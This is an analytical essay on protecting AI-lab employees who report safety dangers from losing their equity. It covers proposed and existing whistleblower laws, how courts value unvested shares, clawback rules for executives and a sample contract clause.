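Dismissing an employee for a protected report would clearly be illegal, but the bill doesn't say whether she gets back the unvested equity she forfeited. If she is reinstated with the same seniority, her vesting might resume with credit for the time she missed. If she doesn't return, she would have to persuade the court that the lost shares count as "back pay otherwise owed" (the only award that is doubled), as compensatory damages or as part of another appropriate remedy.

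### How courts have valued lost equity

Gitau and colleagues note that no authoritative rule covers unvested equity in retaliation cases. They say that courts have sometimes allowed employees to recover lost equity, but have also treated such losses as speculative and dependent on the facts.

They cite *Shah v. Skillz* (2024), in which a California appeals court held that stock options are not "wages". The ruling is less discouraging than it sounds. It limited the kind of claim Gautam Shah could bring over options he lost when the gaming company Skillz dismissed him, but a jury had awarded him millions of dollars for breach of contract over the same options. The case also didn't involve whistleblowing, and "back pay" in a federal statute could mean something broader than "wages" in California's Labor Code.

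In *Greene v. Safeway Stores* (2000), an age-discrimination case, a federal appeals court upheld damages for the gains a dismissed manager missed on his stock options. Safeway's shares were publicly traded, so the loss was much easier to calculate than it would be at a private lab.

To value unvested shares, a court has to estimate whether the employee would have stayed until the shares vested and what they would have been worth then. If the shares are not publicly traded, the court may also apply a discount because the employee could not have sold them freely.

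Suppose a researcher loses $1 million of unvested equity and the court thinks there was an 80% chance that she would have stayed. The court would start from $800,000, and a 25% discount for being unable to sell the shares would reduce that to $600,000. But if the share price had tripled since her dismissal and the court used the later price, the award would be $1.8 million. The choice of date could matter more than either of the other estimates, and the bill gives no guidance on it.

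Listed shares have a daily market price, so Anthropic's listing should make its employees' losses easier to prove. For OpenAI, a court could use the price in a recent tender offer, though the two sides would probably argue about whether the offer was too old.

### The proposal to name equity

Gitau and colleagues want the bill to explicitly include "equity or equity-like compensation" in the back pay that a court doubles. An employee would no longer have to rely on a judge to count her shares, and retaliation would cost a lab much more.

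They argue that a remedy covering 20% to 30% of an employee's loss is inadequate. That range looks low for an ordinary year. They cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Double the cash part alone would be about $479,000 to $624,000, or roughly a full year's pay. Their argument is much stronger when the share price has risen a lot, because doubling a salary doesn't replace that gain.

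The new wording would also leave some of the uncertainty. The equity would still have to be "otherwise owed", and a company could argue that it doesn't owe shares that haven't vested, as California's Supreme Court reasoned about an employee who resigned. Congress could avoid this by explicitly including shares that would have vested if the company hadn't retaliated, and by specifying the date used to price them.

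No company or trade group appears to have argued publicly against naming equity in the bill. Bullock and Arnold found no substantial industry opposition to the bill as a whole in June 2025. Legisletter's bill tracker page *S. 1792* lists eight lobbying filings on the bill by the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, but not the group's position.

An employer could still reasonably object that doubling equity could produce a very large award. If $1 million of shares tripled in value, the doubled award would be $6 million. That much money might tempt an employee who expects to lose her job to file a weak safety report first. Requiring a reasonable belief would stop some of these claims, but the company might settle others to avoid the risk of a trial.

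Restoring the equity only once, while still doubling the salary, would meet much of this objection. The employee would get back what she lost, and Congress could deter companies with a separate fine instead of tying her payout to a punitive multiple of the share price. Gitau and colleagues already propose a fine of up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation, or up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue.

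### Where the federal bills stand

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced S. 1792, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, with five colleagues from both parties on May 15, 2025, according to the U.S. Senate. It went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions that day, and Legisletter recorded no further action by June 2026. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) gives the labs' restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements as a reason for the bill. A companion bill is before the House.

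In June 2026, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought in August that this was the proposal's best chance of a vote. By early December, no reports had surfaced that Congress had adopted the amendment.

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026, is narrower. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law or regulations related to AI. It would not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no federal law or regulation.

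*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, one of the draft's sponsors, says the draft would turn leading state protections into national standards. But according to DLA Piper's description, it would omit SB 53's protection for reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. The draft would partly make up for this by requiring large developers to publish and follow safety plans, since ignoring a plan would then violate federal law.

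Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft would also restrict state law for three years. If that restriction covered whistleblower rules, a California researcher could lose a protection she has now.

Three newer federal AI bills would leave stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None had become law by December 4, 2026, so a lab employee deciding whether to report a danger can't yet rely on them.

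### Protection in the European Union

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers employees, contractors, shareholders and former staff who report breaches of EU law in many fields. Once an employee shows that she made a protected report and was harmed afterwards, the employer must prove that it acted for another reason. The directive also protects some public disclosures, for example when official channels have failed or the danger to the public is imminent.

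Protection for reporting breaches of the EU's AI Act was due to start in August 2026. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so releasing an unsafe model might break EU law even if it breaks no California law. National law decides how much compensation an employee gets, including for equity. It is uncertain how much the EU protection would help someone who works in San Francisco under a California contract. California's section 1102.5 doesn't cover breaches of foreign law.

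### A researcher with $1 million unvested

Suppose the safety researcher with the $2 million grant has worked at a California lab for two years. Her tests show that a new model can guide an unskilled attacker through shutting down a hospital's computers, causing perhaps $50 million in damage. The lab has followed its published framework and said nothing misleading. She tells her manager, then a federal agency. A month later the lab fires her, and she forfeits $1 million of unvested equity.

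Her report fails the first check under Section 1102.5, because she has no reasonable cause to believe that the lab broke a law. The 90-day presumption doesn't help, since it applies only to protected reports. SB 53 covers her job and both of the people she told, but it probably doesn't protect her report either. The expected damage is far below $1 billion, and a human directs the attack. Even if she feared more than 50 deaths, she would have to show that the model acted without meaningful human oversight.

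Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank protect employees who report suspected fraud or securities violations, and the employee here has reported neither. Section 510 of ERISA doesn't help because ERISA probably doesn't cover her grant. She might argue that her dismissal violated California public policy, but courts require that policy to be grounded in a statute or the constitution, and the lab would say it had complied with every relevant statute.

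She would have a much better case under S. 1792 if Congress had passed it. The danger is specific, she told the right people, and she could reasonably believe that the lab's response was inadequate. How much she could recover would then depend on how the court treated her equity.

Suppose her salary is $300,000, she finds no other work, and the court decides the case two years after her dismissal, when all her equity would have vested. Ignoring interest, fees and any discount, and assuming that she isn't reinstated, these are the possible results:

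| | Share price unchanged | Share price tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Salary and equity she lost | $1.6 million | $3.6 million |
| Award if the court excludes equity | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Award if it restores equity once | $2.2 million | $4.2 million |
| Award if it doubles equity as back pay | $3.2 million | $7.2 million |

If the court excludes equity, she recovers three-quarters of her loss at the old share price but a third at the new one. If she had found another job, the court would normally subtract what she earned there, which could make the salary part of the award much smaller.

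Under current law, small changes in the facts could save her claim. If the lab had promised a test in its published framework and then skipped it, and she had said so in her report, both section 1102.5 and SB 53 would probably protect her. It would help her to read the framework and ask a lawyer which rules the lab may have broken before she reports, and to name those rules in writing alongside the danger.

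## Writing forfeiture terms that do not punish speech

A contract can protect an employee whom the law does not. The researcher who warned a federal agency about the hospital attack probably had no claim under current law. Her grant agreement could have given her one by promising her the rest of her equity if the lab fired her for reporting a danger.

A lab that wants to offer such terms can borrow several of them from 401(k) plans, though each one costs the company something.

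| Choice | Closest 401(k) rule | Main cost to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Less pay unvested at any time | Full vesting within three or six years, counting total service | Weaker retention |
| No loss of vested equity | The employer can't take back the legal minimum | It has to sue a thief instead |
| A closed list of grounds for loss | The limit on bad-boy clauses | It can't punish conduct it failed to foresee |
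| An independent decision, with reasons | Written reasons for a denied claim, and a review | Time and legal fees |
| Vesting after a retaliatory dismissal | Section 510 forbids dismissal to stop vesting, but nothing vests automatically | It pays for work the employee never did |
| Equal access to share sales | None, because departing workers can move their vested money | Current staff may sell less |
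| All terms at hiring, none at exit | A summary of the plan for every member | No free release of claims when someone leaves |

### How much pay to leave unvested

The less unvested equity an employee has, the less she can lose if she is dismissed. At a steady share price, the safety researcher's $2 million grant, which vests over four years, pays $500,000 a year. Four yearly grants of $500,000, each vesting over 12 months, would pay the same. But if the lab dismissed her after one year, she would lose $1.5 million of the single grant, while under the yearly grants she would never have more than $500,000 unvested.

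Yearly grants weaken retention somewhat, since a rival would need to replace at most $500,000. They can also pay the researcher less. If the share price triples soon after she joins and stays there, the single grant pays her $6 million over four years. The yearly grants pay $3 million, because the company sizes the last three using the higher price. Many candidates would prefer the single grant, and a lab competing for them may have to offer it.

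Counting total service, as a 401(k) does, would be a bigger concession for the employer, because a new grant to a long-serving employee would vest immediately and give her no reason to stay. A lab could instead shorten the vesting schedule only for later grants.

A cliff gives a company time to find out whether it has hired the wrong person. But a new safety tester may find a problem in month five, and with a six-month cliff the lab could dismiss her then and owe her no equity. A drafter can keep the cliff for people who resign and drop it for people the company dismisses, unless the dismissal is for serious misconduct. On the $2 million grant, a dismissal after five months would then cost the lab about $208,000. Some people dismissed because they were bad at the job would also receive equity.

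### Whether a company may ever take back vested equity

An employer cannot take back the legally protected part of a 401(k) match, even if the worker stole from the employer. If AI developers copied that rule, former staff would not have to guess how the company might read a clause about misconduct.

Lawsuits are slow, and someone who sells stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) may have hidden the money by the time the company wins. Her shares are much easier for the company to reach, so an exception for theft is defensible. However, companies can write much broader exceptions.

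SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had some very broad forfeiture terms. TechCrunch reported in 2024 that the company could buy back the stock of anyone it fired "for cause" at $0 per share. It could also bar staff from selling in tender offers if it ruled that they had committed "an act of dishonesty against the company" or broken its written policies, according to HR Grapevine (2024). Mary Russell, a stock-options lawyer, told TechCrunch that the tender-offer ban sounded unusual. The terms date from before SpaceX's listing and may have changed since.

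A promise never to "cancel" vested equity would not rule out a $0 buyback. It also would not stop a company from refusing to let the holder sell, which OpenAI threatened to do after one former employee hired a lawyer. The promise has to list each of these powers.

### The grounds for loss, and who decides

If the contract has a closed list of grounds for forfeiture, an employee can check before she speaks whether she could lose vested equity for it. Nobody can foresee every kind of wrongdoing, so a careful thief might find a gap in the list. The company could still dismiss and sue that person, but it would lose forfeiture, its quickest remedy.

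Vague grounds carry a larger risk. *SpaceX workers who criticized CEO Elon Musk* (Eidelson and Grush, 2024) reported that in January 2024 the US labor board accused SpaceX of illegally firing eight employees over an internal letter that criticised its chief executive. The accusation, which was not a ruling, concerned their jobs rather than their stock. Still, if a company can treat a critical letter as "cause", a $0 buyback term also puts the writers' vested shares at risk.

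A closed list of forfeiture grounds is still open-ended if it includes a ground such as "breach of company policy," which the company can broaden by writing a new policy.

Who rules on a forfeiture matters about as much as the list of grounds for it. A committee that answers to the chief executive is poorly suited to rule on someone who has criticised the chief executive. A court or an independent arbitrator costs more and takes longer, but the company should rarely need one if the list covers only theft and similar acts.

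The drafter also has to choose a standard of proof. "Clear and convincing evidence" means the company must show its claim is highly probable, while an ordinary civil case requires only that it be more likely than not. Some guilty people will keep their shares under the higher standard. That seems acceptable when the company holds most of the evidence, including the computer logs, and the employee could lose most of what she owns.

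### Equity after a retaliatory dismissal

A promise not to retaliate does little to protect an employee who still forfeits $1 million in unvested equity, so the contract should specify what happens to that equity.

With acceleration, all of her unvested equity vests when she wins her claim. She can then stop dealing with the company, but she receives two years of equity for work she never did. With continued vesting, the equity vests on the original dates, as if she still worked there. The company gives up the same number of shares, but she has to depend on a former employer that may resent her, and she bears the risk that the share price falls while she waits.

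Companies can accelerate vesting without much difficulty. SpaceX moved a staff vesting date from May to April 2026, before its listing, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Moves Up Vesting Schedule for Employee Shares Before IPO* (2026). The main difficulty is tax, because an employee at a private lab could owe tax on $1 million of shares she can't sell. If her RSUs also depend on a stock-market listing, the contract can drop the service condition and keep the listing condition, which would normally postpone the tax until the listing.

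An employee also needs a realistic way to prove why the company dismissed her. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) recommend that other legislators adopt California's 90-day presumption of retaliation and its heavier burden of proof on the employer. A lab can put both rules in a contract without waiting for a legislature.

Ganz and Koch also want the law to protect "duty speech", meaning disclosures someone makes as part of her job. Without that protection, an employer could argue that a tester who reports a dangerous result was only doing her work and so wasn't a whistleblower. The protection matters in contracts too, because safety staff routinely report problems and talk to outside evaluators with the company's approval.

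### Share sales and exit papers

Equal access to share sales means former staff can sell at the same time as current staff, at the same price and up to the same limit. It should also cover sales that attract too many sellers. In the earlier example, where staff offered $10 billion of equity and buyers would take only $7 billion, an equal cut would let each group sell 70% of what it offered. Current staff would sell $4.2 billion instead of $6 billion, so they would bear most of the cost.

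A lab may have a good reason to keep its plans secret from former staff who now work for a competitor. Securities law can make this difficult when they sell their equity, because sellers need enough information to judge the price. The company could still run a separate sale for these former staff on the same terms, and the contract should commit it to doing so.

Notice at hiring is the easiest of these protections to provide. The company gives each candidate the grant agreement, the equity plan and any other document that could affect vested equity, with time for a lawyer to read them. Some candidates will bargain harder as a result. Ganz and Koch also recommend that companies tell staff about their whistleblowing rights, through workplace postings or a yearly notice that each employee acknowledges.

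If the company later wants a release of claims, it can offer severance or new equity in exchange, so a departing employee who refuses is no worse off. Under OpenAI's old exit papers, by contrast, staff had to sign to keep their vested equity.

### Recovering executives' pay under Rule 10D-1

Clawback also has a legitimate use in recovering pay that executives received because of false results or bad risk-taking. The main US rule is the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10D-1. It required stock exchanges to make every listed company adopt a recovery policy by December 1, 2023, according to Grant Thornton's *Clawback of executive compensation final rule adopted*.

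The SEC's clawback rule covers current and former executive officers. The SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2022) cites a Senate report saying the law was never meant to reach rank-and-file employees. The rule applies when a company restates its published accounts to correct a significant error, or makes a smaller correction known as a "little r" restatement (Mayer Brown, 2022). The company then reviews pay from the three completed financial years before it had to restate.

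The company must recover the difference between what an executive received and what she would have received under the corrected figures. If she received a $3 million bonus on reported profits but would have received $2 million on the corrected profits, she owes $1 million, even if she had nothing to do with the error.

The SEC's clawback rule covers only pay that depends on financial results. These include the share price and total shareholder return, according to Vinson & Elkins' *SEC Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Clawback of Executive Compensation*. An ordinary time-vested grant is not covered.

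Companies rarely recover pay from executives. National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026) counted two mandatory clawbacks in 2024 and eight in 2025. That year, 235 companies reported correcting an error, and 90 of them indicated that they therefore had to check whether executives owed money back.

The SEC expected the rule to discourage misreporting, but we can't tell from these counts whether it has. Few clawbacks could mean that executives have become more careful, or that most errors never affected their pay. The rule may also deter little by itself. An executive who inflates profits to gain $1 million, and sees a 30% chance of being caught, still expects to come out $700,000 ahead if repayment is the only penalty. The risk of dismissal or prosecution probably matters more to her.

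The SEC's clawback rule may change. Latham & Watkins' *Is the SEC Clawback Rule Unlawful* argues that the SEC went further than Congress authorised. Mayer Brown's *SEC Sends Three Rulemaking Proposals for OIRA Review* (2026) reports that an SEC roundtable identified clawbacks as one of the requirements to possibly reconsider.

On November 13, 2026, the SEC proposed cutting back what companies disclose about executives' pay. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) explains that most companies would report in detail on two people, the CEO and CFO, instead of five or more. The head of research at a listed lab could then be left out of the pay tables. The existing rules apply for now.

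### Deferring and recovering bankers' bonuses in the UK

UK rules cover more people and more kinds of failure. They apply to "material risk takers", bank staff whose work can significantly affect the firm's risks. The Bank of England's *Remuneration* (2025) distinguishes clawback from malus, which reduces a deferred bonus before it vests.

Banks must defer 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of the rest for at least four years, so £468,000 of a £1 million bonus is deferred. They must be able to claw the bonus back for at least seven years, a period that can extend to ten for senior managers. Risk takers who earn £660,000 or less, with no more than a third of it as variable pay, are exempt from deferral and face shorter clawback periods.

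The PRA and FCA relaxed the deferral rules for UK bankers' bonuses in October 2025. Higher-paid senior managers previously waited up to seven years for deferred bonuses, plus another six to 12 months before they could sell any shares included, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*. A&O Shearman's *UK bankers remuneration reform significant flexibility unlocked* reports that the new rules became mandatory in January 2026 for banks whose performance year is the calendar year.

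The choice of four years was based partly on how long the bad outcomes of risk-taking take to appear. The Bank of England's *PS21/25* (2025) reports an internal analysis in which 70% of them came to light within four years, but fewer than half within three. Around 30% therefore come to light after the deferred bonus has vested, when it can be recovered only through clawback.

This is useful for setting a deferral period, but it doesn't show that bankers take fewer bad risks when their bonuses are deferred. Researchers could test for that effect by comparing risk takers who earn just over £660,000 with those who earn just under it, limiting the comparison to people whose variable pay is no more than a third of their total pay. Only the higher earners in that group have to wait for part of their bonus.

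A bank can cut pay for misbehaviour, serious error or a failure of risk management, even if it lost no money. The regulator also expects banks to consider cutting the pay of people who knew of a failure, or should have known, and did not report it. OpenAI's exit papers did the reverse, putting former employees' pay at risk if they spoke out.

The procedure is fairer than most equity plans require. Staff under investigation can give their side, and the bank must explain any cut in writing. But the regulator wants the list of grounds to be "indicative and non-exhaustive", and gives the pay committee full discretion to add to it. It also expects banks to freeze vesting during an investigation. A lab could copy the hearing and the written reasons but not the open-ended list. If it copies the freeze, it should set a time limit, because an investigation that never ends would have the same effect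 as forfeiture.

### Holding lab executives to safety promises

Rule 10D-1 applies to the executive officers of Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic (since November 18, 2026, when its shares began trading), because all four are listed companies. The rule does nothing for safety, because skipping a safety test doesn't change a company's accounts. But the SEC lets companies adopt broader policies, so a lab's board could write one that covers safety.

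For example, the board could make $2 million of an executive's yearly award depend on the lab completing every test in its published safety framework. If the lab was later found to have skipped a test or misreported a result, the executive would return the $2 million whether or not she was to blame. Because the trigger is an error in the company's own record, the board would have trouble using this term to punish a whistleblower.

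Recovering pay over a skipped safety test is harder than recovering a bonus after an accounting error. Labs write their own safety frameworks and could respond by promising less, whereas outside auditors check accounts against common standards. An outside evaluator such as METR could check the tests, but would need much better access than a lab may want to give. Executives would also have a reason to hide a skipped test, since admitting it would cost them money.

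Someone also has to enforce the policy against the chief executive, and a board he controls is unlikely to demand his money back. SpaceX's share structure lets Elon Musk outvote all other shareholders, according to Bloomberg Tax's *SpaceX Filing Reveals $4.28 Billion Loss, Musk’s Tight Grip* (2026). CII (2026), a group that represents large investors, told the company that equal voting rights keep a board accountable to all shareholders.

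The UK approach would be appropriate for an executive who ignored a warning, because it covers failures to act as well as deliberate wrongdoing. Applying it to ordinary staff would be dangerous, because after an accident a lab could blame the tester who raised the problem for not raising it forcefully enough.

A company could also interpret "misconduct" to include disclosure. OpenAI said it dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 for breaking rules on sensitive information. If their contracts had let the company recover vested equity for serious misconduct, it could have demanded their shares for the same reason. The safest course is to have a broad clawback that applies only to executives' performance pay and a narrow one for everyone's vested equity.

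### A sample clause and five people

The following clause is a starting point for the narrow kind. A lawyer would need to fit it to the company's equity plan, the employee's state and the tax rules.

> 1. The company may not cancel vested equity, force its sale, or restrict its sale more than it restricts sales by current employees, except under paragraph 2.
> 2. The company may recover vested equity, up to the value of its loss, if a court or an arbitrator chosen by both sides finds clear and convincing evidence that the holder deliberately stole from, defrauded or sabotaged the company. The court or arbitrator may freeze the equity while deciding.
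> 3. Paragraph 2 never applies to a report of what the holder reasonably believes is a public danger or a breach of law, if made to a public authority, a manager, the board or a safety evaluator working with the company. This includes reports made as part of the job. It also never applies to public statements that reveal no confidential information. Copying model weights is not a report.
> 4. If the company dismisses the holder because of such a report, the holder's remaining equity no longer depends on further service. If the dismissal comes within 90 days of the report, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the holder without the report.
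> 5. This clause overrides the equity plan and company policies. The holder need not sign anything else to keep vested equity.

Suppose five people each hold the $2 million grant and have worked at the lab for two years.

| What happens | Vested $1 million | Unvested $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| One resigns to join a rival | Keeps it | Loses it |
| One is dismissed for poor work | Keeps it | Loses it |
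| One reports a danger to a regulator and is dismissed for it | Keeps it | Receives it |
| One criticises the company using public facts | Keeps it | Loses it if she resigns or is dismissed |
| One steals model weights | Can lose it, up to the company's loss | Loses it when dismissed |

If a person who joins a rival takes trade secrets with her, the company can sue her as it could anyone else, and it can use paragraph 2 if it proves deliberate theft.

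A dismissal for poor work is harder to judge if the employee filed a safety report a month earlier. The company would need evidence such as critical reviews written before the report. Some weak performers may report a doubtful danger to try to keep $1 million, and requiring a reasonable belief will stop only some of them. A company that keeps honest records should win most of these cases, but it will have to spend money on them.

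The third person could be the researcher who reported the hospital attack. She doesn't have to show that the lab broke a law or that the damage would reach $1 billion, so she gets the $1 million that current law probably wouldn't give her.

The clause protects the critic only in part. The company can't take her vested equity after she leaves, but if she still works there, it can dismiss her and she forfeits her unvested equity. Extending paragraph 4 to all criticism would close this gap, but anyone planning to leave could then attack the company in public and hope to be dismissed with $1 million. A compromise would let a dismissed critic keep vesting for another six months, worth $250,000. Even without that, the clause goes beyond what Ganz and Koch ask of US law. They don't recommend a legal right to make public disclosures, because they consider such a right unprecedented in the US.

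An employee who steals model weights can lose her vested shares only after a hearing. The lab would have to put a value on the weights, but it could probably show a loss above $1 million if a competitor had obtained them. In California, she might argue that vested equity counts as wages and that the lab can't take it back even for theft. The last sentence of paragraph 3 covers an employee who copies the weights and says she meant to warn a regulator. She can describe the test results without copying the weights, and the regulator can ask the lab for the model.

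### Signs that a term is failing

A term can look reasonable when the company writes it and still end up punishing speech. Several signs are visible in the documents:

- The employee has only days to sign, or first sees the term when she resigns.
- She can't show the term to a lawyer, or can't tell anyone that it exists.
- The company can act at its "sole discretion" and doesn't have to give reasons.
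- The grounds for loss refer to policies that the company can rewrite.
- The company can buy back vested equity at $0, or at a price with no stated method behind it.
- Former staff have to meet conditions before a share sale that current staff don't.

Other signs appear only in how the company uses the term. Each year, a board can ask for a list of everyone whose equity the company cancelled, froze or kept out of a sale, with the reason and the date of any safety report the person made. If the company often acts within a few months of a report, or managers can't say who approved a decision, the board should suspend the term until someone independent has reviewed the cases. An empty list is only mildly reassuring, since OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's vested units, yet most departing staff still signed.
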